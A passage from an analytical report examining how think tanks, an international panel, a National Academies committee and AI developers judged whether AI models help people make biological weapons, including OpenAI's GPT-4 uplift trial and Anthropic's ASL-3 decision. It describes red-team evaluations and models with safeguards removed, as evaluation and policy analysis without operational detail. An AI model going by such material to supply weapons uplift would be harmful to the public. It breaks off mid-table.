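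The authors could have asked every interviewee the same question and published the distribution of answers, as the organisers of a Delphi panel do. This would have solved part of the problem without identifying anyone.

CSIS relied on an unnamed expert for the more specific prediction that AI-enabled biological tools would improve substantially within three to five years. The expert also argued that many studies put too much emphasis on what these tools cannot yet do. CSIS supports the expert's views with published work, including a 2024 paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Fordham. But the timetable comes from one person, whose employer CSIS does not name, and CSIS does not indicate whether other experts would have given a different one.

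Workshop hosts can also influence the conclusions through the papers they send participants beforehand. Participants in a roundtable organised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) received three papers in advance, which FAS (2026) printed with its findings. A staff member of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the first, on how to frame the risks. An FAS staff member wrote the second, on how to reduce them. Background papers save time and give people from different fields a common vocabulary, but people who have just read the same account of a problem are more likely to describe it in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Because FAS published the papers, readers can at least compare them with the conclusions.

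Bengio and colleagues record disagreement by citing publications. They cite three references for the view that practical barriers still pose major challenges for novices, and one for the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Readers can look up who holds each view and why, but this method misses anyone who has not published.

### "On the cusp"

The CSIS report's main claim about chatbots is that they are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to develop and acquire biological weapons. In its summary, CSIS attributes this to "recent assessments" of commercial AI. The phrase "on the cusp" comes from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), which describes the company's own tool for searching the internet and writing reports on what it finds. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks.

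CSIS made OpenAI's claim a little stronger when summarising it. OpenAI wrote that its own models were close to being able to help novices "create known biological threats". CSIS applied this to models in general and wrote that they would provide "critical information and step-by-step guidance". The sentence that CSIS quotes from OpenAI does not mention step-by-step guidance. That phrase appears elsewhere in the report, in a quotation from Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, two technology executives and the head of an AI safety organisation, who argued in March 2025 that AI *could* provide it.

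"On the cusp" also means that the models had not yet reached that point. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group rated Deep Research as a "medium" CBRN risk, which CSIS does not mention. Under the company's rules at the time, it could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. But OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, so the medium rating offered little reassurance.

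CSIS also had evidence from AI developers. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the high-risk threshold soon. Anthropic had run a planning trial with its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which a score of 80 percent would indicate a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. One Anthropic employee scored 91 percent with the model's help, but the participants' average was below 80. CSIS reports both figures and gives more prominence to the employee's score. The highest score in a group is a poor measure of a model's effect, because someone will always score highest, and that person may have known more to begin with.

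CSIS concluded from this evidence that LLMs were "rapidly approaching or even exceeding critical security thresholds". "Approaching" is a fair description, but the evidence for "exceeding" was mainly one participant's score, a test on which OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists, and safeguards that companies had adopted as a precaution.

CSIS also discusses an opposing paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found in December 2024 that the published literature did not support the idea that current LLMs significantly increase the risk. CSIS replied that this conclusion relied on OpenAI's January 2024 trial and Anthropic's assessment of its Claude 3 model, and that both companies had since become more worried. This is a good reason to think the older conclusion was out of date. But it also means that the sceptical paper and the CSIS report both depended heavily on the same two companies,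 and that the outside conclusions changed when the companies' assessments did.

### "Could not rule out"

Bengio and colleagues make a more cautious claim in several places. They write that several AI developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. All five references for this sentence have the asterisk that the report uses to mark references from AI companies.

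The companies' statements differed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached its threshold but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI wrote in its report on ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still chose "a precautionary approach" and turned on the safeguards for its "High" category. It used almost identical wording for GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early-warning alert, which is supposed to go off before a model reaches the level of concern.

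The phrase "could not rule out" is closest to Anthropic's wording. It summarizes OpenAI's position reasonably well and Google DeepMind's more loosely. A box in the report sets out the differences.

The claim is well supported as a statement about what the companies decided and why, since a company is usually the best source on its own decisions. It is much weaker as evidence about biology. The panel of government nominees tested no models and commented on a text that described the companies' statements, so it would be wrong to report that experts from around the world had found that chatbots might help people make weapons. A company may also be unable to rule out that risk because its tests were weak or because it ran none, rather than because its model is capable.

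Bengio and colleagues cite one positive experimental result, a study in which models without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" compared with the internet alone. This result also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and the participants wrote plans rather than doing laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found small effects or none, but note that those studies were small and quickly became outdated. They describe the evidence overall as mixed, which seems right.

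### The same evidence in different reports

In their reports, a Washington think tank and an international team of scientists both described becoming concerned about the latest models. The two groups had read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different sources.

| Evidence | Produced by | Use by CSIS | Use by Bengio and colleagues |
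|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | A sign that models could soon help novices | An example of precautionary safeguards |
| Assessment of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | A sign of growing ability | An example of precautionary safeguards, and the main positive uplift result |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat 94 percent of experts | SecureBio and academic partners | Proof that chatbots can give expert-level advice | Proof that they can supply some tacit knowledge |

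Citing a test result again does not make it more likely to be true. Suppose a dangerous model is four times as likely as a harmless one to produce a worrying test result, and we start out thinking the model is equally likely to be either. One worrying result makes it 80 percent likely that the model is dangerous. Three independent worrying results would raise that to more than 98 percent. But if three reports all cite the same result, the probability is still 80 percent, and any fault in the original test affects all three reports.

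The companies' test results are only partly independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each tested their own models, so an error by one would not necessarily affect the others. However, one company's tests of successive models may share questions, graders and assumptions, so five worrying system cards from one developer are much weaker evidence than five separate investigations. Developers also tested in different ways, as DHS had noted in 2024 according to Digital Policy Alert, which makes their results hard to combine even when they point in the same direction.

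The reports share evidence from outside the companies too. CSIS cites Epoch AI's finding that fewer than 3 percent of 370 biological models had any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give 3 percent of 375 tools, which almost certainly comes from the same survey. Epoch AI looked for safeguards in the developers' own publications, so both reports would count a tool as unprotected if its developers had restricted it without mentioning this in their publications.

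Some of the same people also contributed to more than one report. Nicole Wheeler, the second author of the NTI report, belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose staff had taken part in NTI's workshop, were among the international report's reviewers. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and it doesn't always favour the companies. Anson Ho, who had co-written Epoch AI's critique of their biological tests, was also in the writing group. Still, if someone speaks to NTI, comments for CSIS and then advises an international panel, all three contributions reflect one person's opinion.

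The evidence base did become broader. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) draws on controlled uplift trials with people of modest scientific background to argue that chatbots give meaningful help. But two reports that cite the same trial still provide only one trial's worth of evidence, so support for a claim is better judged by counting the separate experiments behind it than the reports that repeat it.

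### The case for asking experts

Interviews and workshops produce results quickly. NTI published its report in October 2023, two months after its workshop and three months before RAND's final results. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that same month, before any controlled study of chatbots and biological attacks had reported its full findings. If officials had relied only on such studies, they would have had to act without advice or put off acting.

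Experts can also address many more topics than an experiment can. RAND tested two chatbots on one kind of task, whereas Carter and colleagues asked about chatbots, biological design tools and automated laboratories. They suggested that a future system might use an LLM to interpret a request in ordinary language and a design tool to carry it out. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents were doing this by 2026. Nobody could have predicted this from a trial of the chatbots available in 2023. However, many statements in the NTI report can never be proved right or wrong, such as that "significant uncertainty remains" about whether and when the tools will be able to design something as complex as a pathogen.

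Some knowledgeable people cannot publish what they know. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Two of NTI's named participants worked for the US government. People in that position can tell an interviewer that an argument is mistaken even when they cannot publish the reason. Readers can't check that reason, so they have to trust both the official and the interviewer.

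Expert judgment is also needed to decide what to test. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that researchers and governments had not agreed on which biological risks mattered most, so early studies tested for different dangers and made different assumptions. The team, led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" was a poor starting point because the term is ambiguous, leaves out accidents, and is hard to apply to AI systems other than chatbots.

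They proposed that evaluators first look for abilities that would substantially simplify, speed up or enable work capable of causing a new pandemic in people, a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, or widespread environmental damage. These abilities would count regardless of the user's intentions. They put these abilities first because there may be little chance to stop such harm once it has begun.

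To show what this might involve, Pannu and colleagues went back to a 2018 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which had identified the main bottlenecks in eleven kinds of biological work. For each bottleneck, they listed developments in AI that might ease it. These are informed guesses, and they combine what AI could already do with what it might do later, so an entry does not mean that a bottleneck has disappeared. But the list gives evaluators specific obstacles to examine, which RAND's single score for each plan did not.

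Pannu and colleagues' order of priorities also depends on a value judgment. They think a remote chance of a pandemic deserves attention first. Past biological attacks by terrorists killed very few people, and a government that mainly wanted to prevent similar attacks would test for different abilities. An experiment could not settle which risk should come first, but they explain their reasons, so others can dispute them.

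They were less convincing when they used existing experiments to predict the future. They cautioned that the early studies were not definitive, but still argued that later models could help attackers. They based this on an assumption of exponential progress and on OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which experts with GPT-4 did better on all five measures, though not significantly. The five measures came from the same participants, so they were not independent, and the result can't be treated like five coin tosses all coming up heads, which happens only about 3 percent of the time. In RAND's exercise, the teams with a chatbot scored slightly lower. These two experiments provided little support for the prediction about later models, though it may well have been correct.

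The review was more useful for identifying missing research. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological AI models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate the safety and security of their systems before release. Pannu and colleagues found no published biosecurity assessment of such a model by an outside group.

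## The National Academies committee of 2024–2025

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine began studying biological AI models in 2024, the same year Pannu and colleagues noted the lack of outside biosecurity assessments of such models. The National Academies are private non-profit institutions that advise the US government. President Biden's 2023 executive order had directed the Defense Department to commission the study, and the committee published its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025.

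The committee concluded that no available AI-enabled biological tool could design a completely new virus. Later that year, researchers announced that they had used AI to design viruses. Whether the committee was wrong depends on what its sponsor asked, what evidence it had and how it worded the finding.

### How a consensus study works

In a consensus study, a committee of volunteer experts must agree on a single text. The sponsor has the most influence at the start. According to the National Academy of Engineering, staff and board members work with the sponsor to write a statement of task, which sets the questions, and to settle the study's length and cost. The Academies' governing board then reviews the plan, often changes it and occasionally rejects it.

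The sponsor is supposed to have no control after that. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, a federal agency may not use a committee's advice if any agency or federal officer managed or controlled the committee. Sponsors do not see the report until outside review has ended, and they cannot suggest changes.

The same law governs how the Academies choose members. They must publish the names and short biographies of the people they appoint and let the public comment. Candidates must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The Academies must make their "best efforts" to avoid appointing anyone with a conflict, unless they decide that it is unavoidable and promptly make it public. Membership must also be "fairly balanced", but the Academies decide what counts as balance.

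Committees gather most of their evidence in public and deliberate in private. The public gets only a brief summary of each closed meeting, and drafts stay confidential. Independent experts then review the draft without the committee knowing who they are. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, they check whether the evidence supports each conclusion and whether the report answers the statement of task "without exceeding it". The committee must respond to every comment but doesn't have to agree, and under National Academies rules one or two outside arbiters judge the revised draft. All committee members must approve the final text.

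This procedure is much stricter than those behind the NTI and CSIS reports. Every member of an Academies committee accepts responsibility for the conclusions, whereas participants in NTI's work did not have to agree with its report's conclusions. But readers cannot see how opinion on the committee divided. If a committee writes that something "may" be possible, the science could be uncertain, or members who were each fairly sure of opposite things could have compromised. The reviewers also can't do much about a badly chosen question, because part of their job is to make sure the report stays within that question.

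### From briefing to publication

The Defense Department paid for the study through an Army Research Office contract, with support from the National Academy of Sciences. In the report's acknowledgments, the committee and staff thank the department for its guidance on the scope. The executive order had called for an assessment of how AI can increase biosecurity risks, including risks from generative models trained on biological data. The committee's eventual charge was narrower and focused on how AI-enabled biological tools might affect the design of transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and on how they might help prevent or respond to one.

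On 21 June 2024, officials from the White House and the Defense Department briefed the committee for about an hour. According to the National Academies, they asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee then held three public information-gathering meetings: two days in Washington in August, one hour online in September and a morning in Washington in October. The National Academies agendas list 21 outside speakers and about ten hours of open sessions. The committee also met privately, including for 45 minutes before the first public session (National Academies, 2024).

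The speakers included John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures and designing proteins two months after they spoke. Others discussed how pathogens cause disease, where biological data come from, and how AI might speed up vaccine development. No session covered who might attempt a biological attack or why past attempts had failed.

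The committee also reviewed the scientific literature and commissioned a survey of biological models, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025). Its author, Brian Hie, was a researcher at Stanford University and the Arc Institute who built such models.

The National Academies committee found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological tools. Most of the published risk assessments, including the MIT classroom exercise and RAND's red-team study, concerned chatbots, which the committee had placed outside its scope. Almost no one had run experiments on the risks of the tools it did review.

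The Academies' principles exclude studies "for which an evidence base is insufficient". The committee largely avoided this problem by assessing what the tools could do, the subject of hundreds of papers, rather than how likely anyone was to misuse them. Its references show that it was still consulting sources in early January 2025. Later that month, before the report came out, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it.

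### What the scope excluded

The committee left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI that might help an attacker with anything other than biological design. It included language models trained on biological data, and it considered how chatbots might one day operate biological tools for their users. It used no classified information and wrote that the report "is not intended to be a threat assessment".

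Most fears about chatbots concern novices and existing diseases, and the committee noted that many dangerous pathogens and toxins need no further engineering. A finding that AI cannot design a new virus therefore does not rule out the risk that a chatbot could help someone work with an existing one. The committee also did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

For a full assessment of risk, the committee referred readers to a framework from the Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The framework has four factors: how usable a technology is, how well the result would work as a weapon, what the attackers would need, and how well society could limit the harm. The committee concentrated on the technology. A reader with intelligence about real groups could combine the committee's findings with the other three factors, but most readers have none.

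The Defense Department had asked about epidemics and pandemics, but the committee also considered threats that would cause only local harm. This mattered because the committee's one definite finding that AI tools could already do something dangerous concerns a local threat.

The committee also commented on chatbots, although it had excluded them. It suggested that the students in the MIT exercise might have put the information they wanted into their questions. It also wrote that current LLMs "cannot reason well", basing this on research into planning problems, but added that their reasoning was improving. That judgment was soon out of date, as o3's results on the virology test showed later in 2025. The Academies do not revise old reports when the science changes, though they may commission a new study.

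The Academies' news release left out most of these limits. In *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), Hannah Fuller of the press office accurately summarised the findings on biological tools, but she did not mention that the committee had excluded chatbots or that it had seen no classified information. Someone who read only the release could easily have thought that the committee had assessed AI in general.

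### Capability with and without AI

The committee called the quantity it was trying to judge ΔAI. The Greek letter delta stands for a difference, in this case the extra capability that comes specifically from AI:

ΔAI = capability with AI-enabled biological tools − capability without them

This is the same idea as uplift, but the committee applied it to a technology instead of a group of novices. The committee used the formula to organise its judgment, and did not measure ΔAI or put numbers into the formula. RAND had a control group, whereas the committee compared published research on AI tools with what it knew of older methods.

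The comparison is still useful. Scientists can already predict some traits of pathogens with older computational methods, so an AI model that predicts those traits equally well has a ΔAI of zero, even if its output looks alarming.

The committee looked for ΔAI at each stage of biologists' design-build-test-learn engineering cycle, in which a team designs something on a computer, makes it in a laboratory, checks whether it works and uses the results to improve the next design. It found the largest ΔAI in generating ideas and designs, some in learning from results, and much less in building and testing, which still require people to do physical work. Automated laboratories could change this, but in 2024 they were expensive, specialised and dependent on human staff.

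The committee's statements about laboratory work seem to conflict. It wrote that the capabilities of AI models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production, but elsewhere it wrote that AI tools reduce laboratory testing by helping users select promising designs. These statements can both be true if AI reduces the number of designs to try without making each one easier to produce.

The second effect could save much more time than faster design. Suppose a company needs six rounds to develop an enzyme, and each round takes one month to design and three months to build and test. The project takes 24 months. If AI made design instant but the designs were no better, the project would still take 18 months. If the designs were also good enough that the company needed only two rounds, it would take six months. Of the 18 months saved, 12 would come from doing fewer rounds of laboratory work,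 even though AI had not made the laboratory work in each round any faster.

### Three findings and their wording

The committee applied this comparison to three tasks of increasing difficulty. It expressed its confidence in ordinary words and attached no probabilities to them.

| Task | Wording in the report's summary | How firm the finding is |
|---|---|---|
| Designing biomolecules, such as toxins | Available tools "are capable of" this, but the threat "likely would be limited to the local level" | Firm about the ability, less firm about the scale of harm |
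| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Available tools "may be capable of modeling very specific features that may predict" relevant traits | Tentative |
| Designing a new virus | "No available AI-enabled biological tool currently possesses the capability" | Firm, but only about tools available at the time |

The main reason for the difference was the data available for training. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, was trained on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories over decades. No comparable dataset exists for how severe a disease is or how easily it spreads, because both depend on many parts of the pathogen, on the person it infects and on their surroundings.

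A large collection of genomes is not enough either. By 2024, one public database held more than 15 million genome sequences from the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists had measured how well the virus escaped immunity for only a small fraction of them, so a model could learn the variants' genetic sequences but little about their effects.

The committee's best argument came from gene therapy, which uses a family of harmless viruses to carry treatments into patients' cells. Researchers have unusually good data on these viruses, legitimate reasons to redesign them, and plenty of money and expertise. Yet they could not reliably predict how a change would affect which cells a virus enters, and they still had to make and test many candidates. If AI could not replace testing for these viruses, it was unlikely to do so for viruses with much poorer data.

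The argument from missing data has a weakness, because the committee considered only publicly available biological data and had no classified access. It wrote that no datasets suitable for training a virus-designing model "are known to exist", but it could not have known about one held privately by a company or a government. Elsewhere it was more cautious and wrote only that existing sequence data were unlikely to be sufficient.

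The wording of the finding about viruses also varies. In the summary, the committee said that no available tool could design a virus "de novo", meaning from scratch, which covers even viruses that infect only bacteria. In its formal conclusion, it made a much narrower claim, that the tools could not be used to design and then build something that replicates, spreads and has epidemic or pandemic potential. A harmless virus designed from scratch by one of these tools would contradict the summary but not the formal conclusion.

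### Who sat on the committee

The National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* includes biographies of all twelve committee members, current at the time of the study.

| Member | Field | Some of the ties listed | Earlier Academies studies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Imperiale, co-chair | Virology | University of Michigan; former federal biosecurity adviser | Chaired the 2018 study |
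| Lynda Stuart, co-chair | Immunology | Institute for Protein Design; formerly Gates Foundation and BioNTech | None |
| Patrick Boyle | Synthetic biology | Ginkgo Bioworks | The 2018 study and one other |
| Kjiersten Fagnan | Applied mathematics | Energy Department's Joint Genome Institute | None |
| Gigi Gronvall | Immunology and biosecurity | Johns Hopkins; State Department advisory board; brief research role for OpenAI | The 2018 study |
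| Heidi Howard | Genetics and bioethics | University College Cork; Google DeepMind | None |
| Ethan Jackson | Computer science | Microsoft | None |
| Suman Jana | Computer security | Columbia; past awards from Google and the Army Research Office | None |
| Jens Kuhn | Virology | Contractor at a government high-containment laboratory | One |
| Bradley Malin | Biomedical informatics | Vanderbilt; consultant to Microsoft | Nine |
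| Amarda Shehu | Computer science | George Mason; formerly National Science Foundation | None |
| Alexander Titus | Computational biology | Avidity Biosciences; formerly Google Cloud and Defense Department | None |

Six members came mainly from the life sciences and six from computing or data science. This was a sensible mix for judging what biological software can do, and a better one than most earlier reports had. Kuhn had worked in a former Soviet weapons laboratory and written about the Soviet programme, so the committee also had firsthand knowledge of the history of biological weapons.

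The committee had less expertise on attackers. No member's biography describes a career in intelligence, law enforcement or the study of terrorist groups. None describes research into how scientists acquire tacit knowledge, although the committee based much of its reassurance on the difficulty of laboratory work. These gaps follow partly from the statement of task, which the Academies use to decide what expertise a committee needs. But when a committee is chosen to fit a narrow question, few of its members are likely to notice what the question leaves out.

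Howard led Google DeepMind's tests of whether language models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She therefore probably knew more than anyone else on the committee about testing chatbots, but the study excluded chatbots. The member list at the front of the report gives only her university, while her biography mentions Google DeepMind.

Three of the twelve, including one co-chair, had worked on the 2018 study that supplied the committee's framework. They knew how to apply it but were less likely than newcomers to question it. Boyle sat on one of the three Academies boards named as responsible for the new study, and Dawn Meyerriecks, one of its nine outside reviewers, sat on another. Another reviewer, Greg McKelvey, co-wrote RAND's more pessimistic 2025 paper on chatbots. Reviewers did not have to endorse the report, so his review does not mean he agreed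 with it.

Four members worked for private companies that develop or use AI or biotechnology, and half of the committee had present or past ties to Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, ranging from a senior job to an old research award. At least four members had worked for, trained in or received money from some part of the Defense Department, which paid for the study. The biographies do not describe any of these ties as a conflict of interest.

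The Academies had good reason to include people who worked for or received money from technology companies, biotechnology firms or the government. Company employees hold much of the knowledge about the newest models, and people who have built a biological tool know where it fails. Scientists who work with dangerous viruses have a better sense than software engineers of what work remains after a computer produces a design. Without people who had such ties, the Academies would have struggled to find a competent committee.

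The Academies have had trouble over such ties before. BioEdge recounts a press investigation that found that nine of the 19 panel members for a 2011 study of chronic pain had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) examined the committee behind a study of genetically engineered crops. The Academies dismissed an outside analysis of that study as unfair. A month later, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, they agreed to review their conflict rules, last updated in 2003, and decided to start noting members' potential financial conflicts in reports.

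People who have spent their careers making a technology useful may find its benefits easier to imagine than its misuse, even if money doesn't sway them. Six of the seven numbered recommendations in the National Academies report call for spending or effort on research, medical countermeasures, data or computing. Only one is mainly about watching for dangerous capabilities. Two of the six call for the government to set up partnerships with private firms, in one case to generate training data, and Ginkgo Bioworks is the kind of company that could take part. In its chapter on benefits, the committee gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine from the Institute for Protein Design, where Stuart, the co-chair, was executive director.

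None of this proves bias. The vaccine is a relevant example, and the sponsor had asked about benefits as well as risks. CSPI, an advocacy group, has argued that a committee's composition strongly influences its conclusions, but its study did not try to evaluate any particular report. Measuring that influence would require a second committee with different members and the same task. Ties also influence members in more than one direction, since people who work on biosecurity for a living have reasons to take the threat seriously.

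The committee's composition matters more for its conclusions about how much the government should spend on biological data than for those about whether a tool can design a virus. Spending is partly a question of priorities, and people who produce such data will tend to rate it highly. The second question is factual, so anyone who designs a virus with such a tool can refute the committee.

### AI-designed viruses

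Within months, researchers did this, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. Axios' *AI designs new virus not found in nature* reported that they had used generative AI to design viruses that could infect and kill a common bacterium. Hie, who had written the committee's survey of biological models, led the group.

The statement in the summary now looks too broad, because AI designed the genomes of the new viruses and the viruses replicated. One can still defend it by reading "de novo" strictly, since the researchers used a known virus as a template. The committee distinguished designs made without any existing example from designs based on a single one. But the news release said that no tool could design "a completely new virus", and few of its readers would have expected an exception so soon.

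The committee's narrower formal conclusion still holds, because a virus that attacks bacteria does not infect people, and the result did not show that AI could predict how severe a human disease would be or how it would spread. The researchers also had to make and test many designs to find the few that worked, as we would expect from the committee's account of the engineering cycle.

The committee's reasoning holds up less well than its formal conclusion. It wrote that designing replicating viruses from the bottom up with protein-design models was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". Hie's group instead used models trained on genomes, one of which, Evo, was already in the survey he wrote for the committee. A suitable tool therefore already existed at the time, but nobody had yet shown what it could do. A review of published results will always miss such abilities, because it can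 only include what someone has tried and reported.

The committee had treated AI agents' use of biological tools as a future development. Once agents could operate these tools, the exclusion of chatbots also became a bigger limitation.

### Advice without a forecast

The committee recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, adopt an "if-then" strategy, deciding in advance which developments to look for and what to do when one occurred. In the National Academies' general form, if someone collects dataset *x*, agencies should monitor for capability *y*, and if someone develops capability *y*, agencies should watch for output *z*. The committee did not predict when AI would be able to design dangerous viruses.

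The committee said, for example, that if scientists use data to establish clear associations between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of disease, agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. It also said that if a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate, agencies should assess the risk that someone will use it to develop weapons.

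Watching for new datasets lets people who disagree about timing still agree on a plan. A member who expected a dangerous capability in two years and one who expected it in twenty could both accept that a certain dataset would be a warning sign. This approach also keeps the government from restricting useful research based on a prediction that may turn out wrong. Data are reasonable to watch because they usually take a long time to collect. The protein structures behind AlphaFold accumulated over decades, so anyone watching them would have had plenty of notice.

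But the plan gives early warning only if large datasets come before dangerous capabilities, so it still depends on a forecast of the order of events, if not their dates. The committee acknowledged that better model designs and training methods might reduce how much data models need, in which case the capability could arrive before the warning. Agencies would also have to know that a dataset exists, which is difficult if a private company or a foreign government owns it.

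The committee wanted agencies to set thresholds that would trigger risk assessment and mitigation, but it did not propose any. It noted that nobody knows how to determine how much data a model would need. Most of its examples end with instructions to "watch", "assess" or "evaluate", and it did not say what should happen if an assessment had a bad result. OpenAI's release rules of early 2025 specified a consequence for such a result.

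The strategy is also in tension with the committee's advice on data. The committee urged the government to fund AI-ready biological datasets and make them public, while treating some biological datasets as the first sign of danger. The two are compatible if agencies check datasets before releasing them. The committee suggested that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful" but did not make one a condition of release.

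Hie's bacterial viruses show why the missing thresholds matter. They were new and could replicate, so they came close to the committee's example of a result that should prompt an assessment of weapons risk. But most of the designs failed, and the committee had not specified how often a model must succeed before it generates viruses "predictably". An agency could therefore reasonably have either started an assessment after the announcement or waited.

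## Anthropic's 2025 decision and the reliance on company tests

The National Academies committee left government agencies to decide which level of capability should prompt action. AI companies could not wait for that decision, because they had to choose how strongly to safeguard each model before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help people make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Almost all the evidence came from tests that Anthropic had run or commissioned.

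OpenAI had tried to design a test for such decisions sixteen months earlier.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model made dangerous biological information easier to get than it already was on the internet.

The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave 25 biologists and 25 students, chosen at random, access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and gave the rest only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks from Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which ones had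 involved GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference among students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make either group noticeably faster or more innovative. None of the differences was statistically significant under the test OpenAI chose, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

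OpenAI had tested each measure on each task separately for experts and students, and applied a Bonferroni correction. If researchers run 50 tests of a drug that does nothing, two or three will probably look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so if OpenAI counted them all, each needed a p-value below 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

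Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated possibilities. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of overall accuracy. He thought OpenAI had probably made an innocent mistake, but one that made the risk look smaller.

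Marcus was right that overall accuracy was the natural main measure. But OpenAI does not mention choosing a main measure in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction is supposed to solve. If OpenAI had published its choice before the trial, there would have been little to argue about. The correction also makes it more likely that a real danger is missed, which fits badly with OpenAI's own view that missing one may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

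Another of Marcus's examples was weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. GPT-4 may have made such a score four times as likely, but if it had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least four of those five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

Even a statistically significant result would not have shown that a gain of 0.88 points matters, and OpenAI called for research into how large a gain would be dangerous. "At most" was also too strong, because 0.88 was an estimate and the true gain could have been larger.

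The trial also could not show whether experts gained more than students because they knew more biology or because they used a less restricted chatbot. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent a good deal of their time dealing with its refusals.

OpenAI says each of the five tasks in the trial concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. This makes Walsh's complaint that the trial used a single scenario doubtful. His objection to the scoring is stronger, because participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones, so any help GPT-4 gave with those later steps might not show up in the scores.

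### The threshold for stronger safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, links a model's protections to what it can do. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic said when it announced its first use of ASL-3 that this level adds software that monitors conversations as they happen and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also adds security measures to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model.

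Anthropic defined the threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because a long series of small improvements might never look significant if each model were compared only with the one before it.

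The next threshold, ASL-4, concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was still far below it.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a report on the results, and a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it. Anthropic also consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Internal criticism is useful, but both decision-makers worked for the company that wanted to sell the model.

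### The planning trial

In the test closest to a real attempt, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

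| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
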